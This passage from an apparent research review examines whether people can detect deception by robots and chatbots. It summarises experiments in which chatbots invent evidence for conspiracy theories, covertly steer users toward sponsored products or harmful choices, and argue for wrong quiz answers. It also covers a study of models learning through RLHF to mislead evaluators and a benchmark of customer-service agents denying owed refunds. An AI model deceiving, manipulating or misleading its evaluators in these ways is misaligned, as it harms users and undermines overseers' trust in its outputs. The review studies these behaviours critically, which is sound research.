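Of the 24 players who received the wrong tip, 18 discussed the robots' intentions in interviews afterwards. Sixteen described a deliberate attempt to deceive them, and two thought the adviser had made a mistake. Players in this group also rated the adviser as less competent and less warm than the other group did, although the difference in warmth (t = 1.8) was not significant at the usual two-sided threshold. They also expressed more negative attitudes towards robots in general on all three of the study's scales.

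The celebration probably helped players recognise the deception, since it suggested a motive, but it also makes the drop in ratings harder to interpret. The players had lost their winnings and watched two robots gloat about it, and either could have annoyed them whether or not they suspected a lie. A group that received the same wrong tip without the celebration would have helped to separate these explanations. One player called the robot's behaviour "worse than humans", but nobody in the experiment had a human adviser, so the results can't show whether the anger had anything to do with robots.

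Noticing a robot's deception doesn't always damage a person's relationship with it. Vázquez's players were no less willing to play again after learning that the referee had lied, and another group of players found a robot more engaging when it cheated at rock-paper-scissors. An exercise robot that claimed to have feelings it didn't have received higher trust ratings than a neutral one, although some people considered it deceptive. In these cases the deception did little harm or was meant to help people, whereas the lamp robot took their winnings.

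Even when trust falls, people may not get better at catching the robot's next lie. The card players who grew reluctant to accept suggestions may only have shifted their response criterion, rejecting good suggestions along with bad ones. To test this, researchers would have to let people discover one lie and then have them judge new truths and lies from the same robot. A second group would do the same with a person in place of the robot.

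## Experiments with chatbots that mislead

The robots described so far recited lines that researchers had written. A chatbot can produce its own false claims, fit them to what a person has just typed and answer objections. In experiments with misleading chatbots, researchers usually record whether people end up believing something false, but rarely ask them whether the chatbot was deceiving them.

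### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) reported four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued for the theory with half the participants and against it with the rest, and everyone rated their belief again. Participants usually sent four or five messages. They knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that what they read might be inaccurate.

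The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The researchers allowed both to invent evidence. In the third experiment, they told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. The fourth used four newer models, which were also allowed to invent evidence. The last column of the table gives the share of the chatbot's factual claims for the theory that an automated fact-checker rated false.

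| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

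The remaining model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when its instructions were to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points.

In the first two experiments, the chatbot was about as effective at raising belief in a theory as at lowering it. More lying did not make a model more persuasive, since Gemini 3 Pro made false claims about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but raised belief less. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations where GPT-4o argued for a theory, belief rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments. The chatbot could mislead people without lying, by stating suggestive facts and omitting context.

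People also thought well of the chatbot that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against the theory. They said the misleading chatbot gave them more new information and found it less adversarial, perhaps because it agreed with something they already partly believed, but they saw no difference in bias between the two. General trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the misleading conversations and by 0.37 after the others.

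The second experiment produced similar ratings, though the difference in trust was not quite significant. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments, they reported higher ratings for the chatbot that argued against the theory. It is therefore safest to treat the misleading chatbot's advantage as a result about GPT-4o.

Afterwards, the researchers told participants that the chatbot might have made things up, and another chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, one participant's belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction. These corrections came within minutes, so they provide little evidence about correcting beliefs people have held for months. People may also have believed the second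 chatbot for the same reasons they believed the first.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, while its arguments against the theories stayed about as effective. The rise shrank partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often drifted into arguing against it. It was also less persuasive when it did argue for the theory. The instruction protected people by changing what the model wrote, and there is no sign that they became better at spotting falsehoods.

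### What a change of belief leaves out

Nobody asked Costello's participants whether the chatbot was lying or which of its claims were false. One participant could have spotted an invented document and still found the rest of the case persuasive. Another might have noticed nothing and kept their belief out of stubbornness. The belief score would classify the first as misled and the second as not misled, even though only the first detected a lie. It also can't separate the effects of false and true claims, and most of GPT-4o's claims were not false.

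The experiments still offer some evidence about whether people can tell a good case from a bad one, because they include arguments on both sides. Nearly all the theories were false, so if people could tell the difference, the chatbot should have lowered belief more easily than it raised it. On average, GPT-4o with permission to invent did not. But large shifts in belief were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points in that condition, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory.

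People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a lower threshold for belief than poorer sensitivity. Costello and colleagues conclude that people "cannot audit veracity mid-conversation". This may well be true, but participants were not asked to check whether anything was true, so the conclusion is a guess about what would happen if they tried.

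In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation, and these posts suggest that some of them kept their doubts. When the chatbots argued against a theory, the share of people who would publicly support it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for one, private belief rose by 23 points, but the share who would publicly support it rose by only 8.8 points, which was not quite significant. Participants might have been unsure of what they had just read, or they might have believed it and worried about looking foolish.

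### Good and bad advice from the same source

Costello's experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether a machine misleads people more easily than a person does. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They gave 888 people a ten-question, two-choice quiz on subjects such as trivia and forecasting, and paid them for correct answers. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a person who earned money for persuading them, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that its input might not be helpful.

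| Partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone were right 70.2% of the time. Claude therefore raised people's accuracy more than the human persuaders did when it was honest, and lowered their accuracy more when it was dishonest.

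These figures allow a rough calculation of sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c). With Claude, quiz takers accepted 82.4% of right suggestions and 44.9% of wrong ones, so d′ is about 1.06 and c is about −0.40. With a human partner, d′ is about 1.09 and c is about −0.23. Someone working alone who is right 70.2% of the time would agree with 70.2% of right suggestions and 29.8% of wrong ones, which also gives a d′ of about 1.06.

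By this calculation, both kinds of partner had little effect on people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They mainly changed how readily people agreed, and Claude did so more than humans. The study's separate figures for how often people complied give higher values of d′, about 1.3 for Claude and 1.4 for humans, but the larger difference is again in the threshold. The invented human and machine speakers in the opening example differed in the same way.

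A d′ above 1 is far higher than the usual 0.2 in lie detection because quiz takers already knew many of the answers, so it mostly measures their knowledge of the subject rather than their skill at reading the persuader. Claude also wrote about five times as many words per exchange as the human persuaders, so its advantage may have come more from its wording and effort than from anything specific to machines.

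People became warier of Claude as the quiz went on. Their compliance with its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their compliance with its right answers barely changed. Liu and colleagues also examined people who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it. After such an episode, compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%, about the same as compliance with human persuaders throughout the quiz. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people trusted Claude more than humans at first and lost that extra trust once they caught it misleading them.

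In a second experiment, the model DeepSeek v3 had a smaller advantage over human persuaders. People accepted 34.7% of its wrong answers, compared with 28.2% of the humans' wrong answers. The difference for right answers was not significant. The human figures came from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to a human or DeepSeek.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested how people respond when an AI system explains a false verdict. Each of 1,192 people rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". After each rating, an AI system called the statement true or false, and the person could revise the rating. About half of the verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation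 written by the language model GPT-3.

Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than false verdicts without explanations did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. Neither lower trust in AI nor a higher score on a test of reflective thinking reliably protected people from being misled. Explanations were less convincing when they did not logically support the verdict.

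Taken at face value, the comparison with honest explanations implies that people's sensitivity was below zero, meaning they found the machine's lies more convincing than its truths, but the result may instead reflect how much room the ratings had to move. An honest verdict often confirms what a person already thinks, so the rating can change little, while a deceptive one more often contradicts it. The study also mislabels one of its printed examples. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If other items had the same problem, some people who seemed to be deceived were right.

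### Asking people to find the deception

In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two chatbots about a fictional crime, such as an offensive message sent from the festival's email account. The visitors knew that one chatbot had permission to lie. They could ask each chatbot up to four questions and then had to choose one to shut off. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. In 415 completed games, players picked the deceiver 56.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

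This is not directly comparable with the 54% that Bond and DePaulo found for human speakers. Players were choosing between two speakers, so believing both was not an option and truth bias could not affect the score. Comparing two speakers is also easier than judging one alone. Signal detection theory corrects for this with the formula

d′ = √2 × z(share correct)

which gives a d′ of about 0.23. That is close to the 0.2 or so for human liars, although the margin of error runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.4, and these players heard several answers where Bond and DePaulo's judges usually heard one short message. The game gives no reason to think that people are much worse at catching a chatbot than a person. They are poor at both.

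Asking more questions did not help. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. Players who accused a chatbot outright were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't, though that gap could just barely be due to chance. A simple statistical program that used only features of the chatbots' wording identified the deceiver in 75.6% of games, so the transcripts contained usable evidence. But the deceptive chatbot was free to tell the truth, so some players may have had no lie to find, and in one scenario the honest chatbot also had something embarrassing to hide.

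People have also judged a machine's honesty while playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen games between people and Cicero, an AI system built for the game. Players marked the messages they thought were lies and the opponents they thought were machines. They could reliably identify Cicero. It won nearly every game but deceived and persuaded less than the human players did, so it is a poor test of whether people can catch a skilled artificial liar.

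A machine can also mislead people without being instructed to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training that rewards answers people approve of. Human evaluators judged whether computer programs written by the models were correct. After the training, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and they accepted more of the wrong programs. They were explicitly classifying programs as correct or incorrect, and did not have to decide whether the model was being honest.

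Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured people's choices and their awareness of deception in the same experiment. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", without telling participants. When the chatbot had instructions to push these books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those using a search engine that listed the sponsored books near the top.

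Afterwards, the researchers asked whether people had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuasive chatbot said they noticed any, but about 80% of the books these people named were sponsored. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), and only 14.6% noticed any steering.

People missed the steering mostly because they weren't suspicious. Few considered that the chatbot might have a motive, and those who did could usually say what it was promoting. This fits truth-default theory well. Being asked about steering may itself have made people suspicious, so unprompted detection may be even rarer. However, praise for a sponsored book can be true, so missing the hidden motive is not quite the same as missing a lie.

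### When another model is the judge

Some studies of how often a model's lies are detected use no human judges. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) used Mafia, a party game in which a few "mafia" players pose as townspeople while the others try to identify them. The researchers simulated 35 games in which GPT-4o controlled all ten players, and took 28 games between people from an earlier dataset. Another language model, GPT-4-Turbo, then read the transcripts without the players' roles and named the two players it judged to be mafia.

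GPT-4-Turbo identified at least one mafia member in 52.3% of the transcripts from GPT-4o's games and 58.6% of those from human games. It identified both members in 8.1% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 12.6% of the human ones. The researchers conclude that language models deceive more effectively than people, but the evidence is weak. Random guessing would have found at least one member in 37.8% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 40.3% of the human ones, so part of the gap comes from the difference in the number of players. The percentages also count each game several times, because GPT-4-Turbo judged it once for each day, using the transcript up to the end of that day. With so few games, a six-point difference could easily be due to chance, and it reversed on the fourth day, for which there were only 17 transcripts.

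The two sets of transcripts also differed greatly in message length, with GPT-4o's players writing about 110 words per message and the human players about six. GPT-4-Turbo may have struggled with the longer messages or with telling apart ten players who wrote in the same style. The study can't show whether human readers would find the human mafia harder or easier to catch than GPT-4o's.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) also uses simulated customers. This benchmark tests 18 models as customer-service agents. In a typical case, a shopper is entitled to a refund to their card, but the company would prefer to keep the money. The researchers first ask the model a neutral question to check that it knows what the customer is owed. If the model then denies this to the customer, ignorance is an unlikely explanation, so the benchmark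 is unusually good at separating lies from errors.

The simulation is much less useful for learning about listeners. A language model plays the customer, and GPT-5.1 reads the conversation and judges whether that customer caught the lie. The researchers also set how far the customer trusts the agent, and they designed trusting customers to be less likely to look up the policy. Because the simulation assumes that trust reduces detection, it can't show whether this happens with real shoppers.

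Two studies of language models in economic games have similar limits. They show when models deceive, but they do not ask people to judge whether a model is telling the truth. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models bargained with each other over goods, and another model scored their honesty and credulity. Models with private information were systematically dishonest, and their partners were mildly credulous, but the lies did not win better deals. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) had 18 models choose a move in a game and send the other player a message, and counted how often the message did not match the move.

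### Ratings, beliefs and detection

People can find a chatbot helpful even when it steers them towards harmful choices. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with a chatbot that was either neutral or secretly pushing a harmful option. In emotional dilemmas, such as a conflict with another person, about 42% of decisions shifted towards a harmful option with the manipulative chatbots, compared with 13% with the neutral one. Yet 76–86% of people called the manipulative chatbots helpful, compared with 87% for the neutral one. Only 8–10% mentioned an ulterior motive in their feedback, though nobody had asked them about one. In financial decisions, people mentioned ulterior motives more often (13–29%), but harmful shifts were also more common, so greater suspicion did not go with better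 choices.

The designs also differ in whom they allow researchers to compare.

| Experiment | What it measures | Who judges | Same task with human deceivers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Belief change, ratings | People | No |
| Danry and colleagues | Belief change | People | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Quiz answers | People | Yes |
| Sabour and colleagues | Choices, ratings, unprompted suspicion | People | No |
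| Salvi and colleagues | Choices, explicit detection | People | No |
| Candussio and colleagues | Explicit detection | People | No |
| Kao and colleagues | Explicit detection | A language model | Yes |

None of these experiments had people classify lies from both humans and chatbots. Liu and colleagues came closest, but a quiz taker may reject a wrong answer because they know the right one, without judging whether the persuader is honest.

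Higher ratings for a machine also do not necessarily mean that it has more influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. The chatbots had no instructions to deceive anyone. Participants rated them as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, the reverse of what Finkel and Krämer found with recorded speeches. They also rated the chatbots as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups, so researchers who had collected only the ratings might well have wrongly concluded that people were more likely to act on a chatbot's advice.

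## The belief that machines are impartial and have no motive to lie

People sometimes rate a machine as more trustworthy than a person, and one proposed reason is that the machine seems to have nothing to gain by lying. Suppose a phone shop's chatbot falsely tells a customer that last year's model will get no more security updates. If a salesperson said this, the customer might think of commission. A chatbot earns no commission and has no favourite brand, so the customer may assume it is neutral. In truth-default theory, a motive for lying is one of the main triggers of suspicion. The customer sees no such motive and buys the newer phone without checking the claim.

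This reasoning leaves out the shop, which wrote the chatbot's instructions and profits from the sale, even if the chatbot has no interests of its own. People can easily overlook this, as most did in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. The machine heuristic also has a negative form, in which the customer may trust the chatbot less because they think a machine can't understand what they need. A speaker with no motive to lie can still be wrong, so neutrality is a good reason for belief only if the speaker is also competent.

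People often expect AI to behave fairly and cooperatively, though they feel less obliged to treat it the same way, according to the review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026). But a high opinion of machines isn't always an opinion about their motives. *Machine heuristic* (2024) presents a seven-item scale for measuring the heuristic and six sets of labels that indicate it: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Only "fair" is clearly about impartiality, so someone could score highly because they think machines are good at arithmetic.

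### The travel agent experiment

*Machine Heuristic* (Sundar and Kim, 2019) tested whether the belief affects what people will entrust to a machine. The 160 participants used a chat agent, either human or machine, to find and buy a plane ticket. After finding a flight, the agent asked for their credit card details, and participants reported whether they intended to provide them. Their responses to five statements about interacting with machines measured how strongly they held the machine heuristic.

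Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* reports that participants were more willing to give their details to the machine than to the human, and that this preference came from people who believed strongly in the heuristic. Weak believers were as willing to disclose to one as to the other. Strong believers were more willing than weak believers to disclose to the machine, but the two groups did not differ when the agent was human.

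This pattern makes it unlikely that strong believers were just more trusting in general, because they would then have trusted the human agent more too. But it doesn't prove that the belief caused the disclosure, since the researchers measured the belief without changing it. For example, people who often shop online might think well of machines and also be used to typing card numbers into websites.

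Another problem is that Sundar and Kim define the heuristic as the rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. If the five statements measured that, the experiment comes close to showing only that people who trust machines trust machines. The definition based on objectivity and precision is more useful, because someone can believe a machine is objective without trusting it, so researchers can test whether that belief leads to trust.

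Sundar suggested that people may trust machines because they believe machines don't gossip or intend to use their information unlawfully. He also warned that the people who run the machines could exploit this belief, for instance in phishing scams. However, the experiment measured willingness to share a card number, which is different from believing a statement. A customer might trust a machine to keep the number safe and still doubt its claim that only two seats are left on the plane.

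The belief may depend as much on people's opinion of other people as on their opinion of machines. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024), a study of content moderation, found that people who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive towards machines. In *AI Agency in Fact-Checking*, Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied 506 people who saw news about conspiracy theories. Those prone to believe such theories could be more willing to help correct the news when the fact-checker was an AI, and the positive machine heuristic seemed to explain this. The researchers suggest that a conspiratorial outlook comes from scepticism about humans, which might not extend to machines.

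### Equal trust for different reasons

A machine's lack of human qualities can also count against it. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 American adults simulated social media posts with a label from either an AI fact-checker or human fact-checkers. The label cited contradicting evidence, pointed to suspicious wording or gave no explanation.

On average, participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers equally. Their trust depended on how much the fact-checker's label made them see an algorithm as more objective and precise than a person, and how much it made them see an algorithm as lacking human judgment. In Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, Mengqi Liao says these positive and negative views can cancel each other out, which could explain why earlier comparisons of AI and human fact-checkers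 gave inconsistent results.

The balance between the two views depended on how posts were checked. Participants trusted AI more to scan posts for warning signs in the wording, and trusted humans more to combine evidence from several sources. People were more likely to think the algorithm lacked human judgment when it cited evidence, even though they understood this method better than the one based on wording. This would mean that the phone shop's customer finds a chatbot more credible when it reads out a specification than when it weighs up reviews.

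With about 145 people for each kind of fact-checker, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in trust of less than a third of a standard deviation. Average trust can also be equal because people don't care whether the source is a human or a machine, and Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) favour an explanation of that kind for their results in *Normalizing AI*. Their 233 participants read a short post containing an accurate or inaccurate claim, on the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Across the whole sample, ratings of credibility, objectivity, bias and accuracy did not differ significantly between the human and AI profiles.

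People who held the machine heuristic more strongly rated the source higher on all four measures. Ratings of the journalist and the bot differed only among strong believers, in an analysis that Jung and colleagues added afterwards. But the association between the heuristic and higher ratings held across the whole sample, which included people who had read a human journalist's post. The theory does not easily explain this, because believing that machines are objective shouldn't make a human journalist seem objective. Perhaps the questions about machines partly measured a general readiness to find sources credible. The travel agent experiment found no such effect for the human agent, but that experiment is seven years older, and people may now pay less attention to whether a source is a machine.

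### Less biased but less trusted

People may not trust a machine more than a person even when they think it is less biased. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, an experiment on political news, found that people saw AI journalists as less biased than human journalists but trusted the humans more and had more positive attitudes towards them.

In an experiment in Germany, 1,059 people read the same accurate advice about nanoparticles in sunscreen, either from a chatbot or from a scientist. They rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 out of 7, compared with 5.11 for the chatbot) and the scientist's information as more credible. They also rated the scientist as more objective, although the researchers had predicted that the chatbot would be.

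In that experiment, perceived objectivity statistically accounted for more than half of the difference in trustworthiness and nearly all of the difference in credibility. Objectivity may well matter to trust, consistent with the theory, but participants didn't rate the machine as more objective. Their ratings of objectivity and trustworthiness were also so closely related that many may not have distinguished between the two.

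Finkel and Krämer also tested the machine heuristic, using robots and smart speakers, and their results again favoured humans. Participants thought the machines were less able to understand what others think and feel, and the study found that this partly influenced how credible the machines seemed. Neutrality may even have lowered the machines' ratings for goodwill, because a speaker with no interests has no reason to care about the listener, even if it also has no reason to harm them.

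*News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less* (Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues, 2022), the largest of these tests, used both true and false statements, so it can show whether a machine label affects people's ability to tell them apart. In its two experiments, 4,034 Americans judged real headlines about COVID-19, half true and half false, each labeled as the work of a human or an AI reporter. To keep participants from assuming that the AI had better sources, the instructions said that both kinds of reporter worked from the information available to them and their outlets.

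The AI tag lowered belief, when it should have raised it if people reasoned that a machine has no motives and so reports the facts. The table shows the tag's effect on perceived accuracy, on a scale from one to four.

| Experiment | Effect on true headlines | Effect on false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Each person saw only one kind of reporter | −0.068 | −0.085 |
| Each person saw both kinds | −0.140 | −0.143 |

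The AI tag lowered belief in true and false headlines by about the same amount. In the experiment where people saw only one kind of reporter, they rated true headlines about 0.31 points higher than false ones overall, and the tag changed this gap by less than 0.02. People became slightly more sceptical but not noticeably better or worse at telling true from false. This is a shift in the response criterion, like the one in the invented example of the human and machine speakers, but in the opposite direction.

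The effect on belief was also tiny compared with the effect on trust. People who saw only AI reporters rated their trust in them at 2.57 out of 5, while those who saw only human reporters rated theirs at 3.30. A researcher with only the trust ratings would probably have expected people to reject far more of the AI's headlines than they did.

In *Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022), people saw video recommendations on an interface with either machine or human cues. Among people who saw machine cues, those who trusted machines more had a more negative attitude towards the recommendations. They may have expected more from the system, but that is a guess.

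### Promises from a robot, a person and a box

The evidence so far comes mostly from text and recordings, but people may think differently about the motives of a robot in the same room. In *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021) had 162 people in Pisa play a game with one of three partners: a robot with a realistic woman's face, an actress dressed to look like the robot, or a computer in a box that lit up. All three spoke the same lines in the actress's voice.

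The participant could opt out, in which case both players received €5. If the participant stayed in, the partner chose whether to roll a die. Rolling gave the partner €10 and the participant €12, except that the participant got nothing if the die came up one. Not rolling gave the partner €14 and the participant nothing, so the partner had a reason to betray anyone who stayed in. Rolling was worth an average of €10 to the participant (five-sixths of €12), so staying in had a higher expected payoff than opting out only if the participant thought the partner was more than 50% likely to roll.

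Before the participant decided, the partner either promised to roll or made a neutral remark, such as wishing the participant good luck. Overall, 80% of participants stayed in with the robot, 77% with the box, and 60% with the actress. The difference between the robot and the actress was significant on both of the researchers' tests, while the difference between the box and the actress was significant on only one.

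That result fits the idea that people see machines as having no motive. The actress kept her winnings, so she had an obvious reason to betray the participant, while a box had little to gain from €14. But participants knew that the machines followed their own rules rather than choosing at random, so they couldn't assume the machines would cooperate. The actress also had to wear the robot's hair and keep her face still, which might have made participants suspicious of her.

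Overall, a promise did not significantly raise trust in any of the three partners. Cominelli and colleagues then divided participants by how human they had rated their partner. The table shows the share who stayed in, with the number of people in brackets.

| Partner | How human the partner seemed | After a neutral remark | After a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Less | 67% (12) | 73% (15) |
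| Robot | More | 85% (13) | 100% (10) |
| Actress | Less | 55% (11) | 37% (8) |
| Actress | More | 53% (15) | 86% (14) |
| Box | Less | 71% (21) | 79% (19) |
| Box | More | 80% (10) | 79% (14) |

The promise mattered most when the actress seemed human. The researchers found a similar pattern for the robot, but it rests on two people in 13 opting out after a neutral remark and none after a promise. Participants also rated their partner after making their choice, so some may have rated it as more human because they had decided to trust it.

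If the pattern is real, it suggests that people trust a machine and a person for different reasons. A promise gives a person a reason to cooperate, because most people dislike breaking their word. It gives the box no such reason, since the box doesn't seem capable of giving its word, and most people trusted it whatever it said. That kind of trust may not help a lying robot much, because people who stay in because they expect the machine to follow its rules haven't necessarily believed what it told them.

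Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022), in *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, also compared an AI, a robot and a person. Their 258 participants in Japan did mental arithmetic or identified emotions in photographs of faces after seeing a partner's answer. Before the arithmetic, people trusted the AI more than the human partner. There was no such difference before the emotion task, where a machine's precision would seem less useful.

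Average trust in the robot fell between trust in the AI and trust in the person, and Maehigashi and colleagues conclude that it resembled neither. That conclusion is too strong, because they report significant differences only between the AI and the person. The partners also had no reason to deceive, so the ratings were probably about competence. Such ratings can favour a machine even if nobody thinks about its motives.

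### Bringing a motive to mind

If people believe machines because they don't think of a motive to lie, pointing one out should make people harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed a political issue with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read a short warning that chatbots can have motives beyond providing accurate information and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

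The warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48%. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue did not significantly add to the effect, so a general reminder that it might have a motive seems to have been enough. Their general trust in AI hardly changed. This fits the theory that a motive matters when people think of it during a conversation, and that their general opinion of AI matters much less. However, the warning also mentioned honest mistakes and one-sided information, so the mention of a motive may not explain the whole effect.

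DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, challenged the belief in neutrality more directly. Each of their 2,144 American participants held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to be truthful and argued for the economists' view. Some participants first read that its training data favoured sources sympathetic to the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

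The strongest message reduced persuasion by 28%. The share of people who completely abandoned the misconception fell from 34.4% with no message to 22.1% with it. People who saw the message also wrote more and argued more, so they weren't just ignoring the chatbot. But because the chatbot was trying to correct them, their suspicion helped them keep a mistaken belief. Thinking about a motive made people harder to persuade, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it made them better at judging what was true.

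Another group read that ChatGPT had biases in no particular direction and that AI companies try to correct them. Messages about bias against people's own party reduced persuasion significantly more than this one did. A fault that someone is trying to fix doesn't imply that the machine favors a side, so it may not suggest a reason to deceive. In a related German experiment with 508 people, a disclaimer that the sources and quality of a chatbot's data were unknown had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot. More than half of the participants failed a check on whether they remembered the disclaimer, but excluding them didn't change the result.

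None of the persuasion or rating experiments follows every step from recognising a machine to leaving its false statement unchecked. Sundar and Kim, and Liao and colleagues, measured the belief in machines and the trust that went with it. Longoni and colleagues compared true and false statements but did not measure whether people thought the AI was impartial. Jung and colleagues came closest by combining inaccurate claims with ratings of bias and accuracy, but a bias rating doesn't show whether participants considered that the news bot might have a reason to lie. Orchinik and Rand changed what people thought about motives, but the chatbot argued about political attitudes, which people can't easily classify as true or false.

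### When machines have the advantage

The comparisons of machines with people gave very different results, partly because they put different questions to people in different situations.

| Study | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sundar and Kim | Whether to give a travel agent a card number | Machine ahead |
| Cominelli and colleagues | Whether to risk €5 on a partner | Robot and box ahead |
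| Maehigashi and colleagues | A partner, before starting a task | AI ahead for arithmetic, no clear difference for emotions |
| Liao and colleagues | A fact-checker | No clear difference |
| Jung and colleagues | A journalist or news bot | No clear difference |
| *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* | A political journalist | AI less biased, human more trusted |
| Longoni and colleagues | News headlines and reporters | Human ahead |
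| Finkel and Krämer | A speaker giving correct or false information | Human ahead |

Machines did best when the task called for precision or when a person could profit by cheating. A human travel agent could misuse a card number, and the actress could take €14. In both cases the listener also had something to lose, so these results can't separate the effect of higher stakes from that of the human's motive. Humans did best as reporters, scientists and speakers, who had no obvious reason to deceive and whose work calls for judgment. The phone shop's chatbot would probably do better than a salesperson on commission, but might do worse than an independent reviewer.

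Having a body made no consistent difference to how much people trusted a machine. In the Pisa study, people trusted the robot and the box about equally, and Finkel and Krämer found that people considered both robots and smart speakers less trustworthy than humans. A human appearance may matter more when a machine makes a promise than when it states a fact, but the evidence comes from small groups.

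Whether people favour an AI or a human can depend on the question they are asked. Readers of political news rated the AI as less biased but the human as more trustworthy, so a study that asked only one of these questions would have found a clear preference for one source. Neither question measures how many of the AI's false statements those readers would believe.

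## Missing and misread signs of lying in a machine's manner

A hotel guest asks whether the pool is open. A receptionist who has been told to say, falsely, that it is closed for cleaning might blush, hesitate or look away. A reception robot with the same instructions would give the same answer in its usual voice and at its usual speed. One explanation for people's trust in machines is that nothing in the machine's manner arouses suspicion.

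Demeanour is how honest a speaker looks and sounds, apart from what they say. Leakage is unintended behaviour, such as a glance or hesitation, that reveals what a speaker is hiding. An honest person who always avoids eye contact has a poor demeanour but leaks nothing. A calm, friendly thief who keeps glancing at the drawer holding the money leaks a lot.

*Honest Non-Signals* (Mishra, 2026) describes a similar argument about chatbots by Andrew Maynard. As in truth-default theory, people believe what they hear unless something gives them a reason for doubt, and Maynard suggests that chatbots may not provide one. This hypothesis concerns polish, warmth and the lack of a visible agenda rather than blushing or gaze. It predicts that people will believe machines more, but not that they will be worse at telling a machine's lies from its truths. Whether they are worse at this depends on how much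 information a liar's manner contains.

### How much a liar's manner gives away

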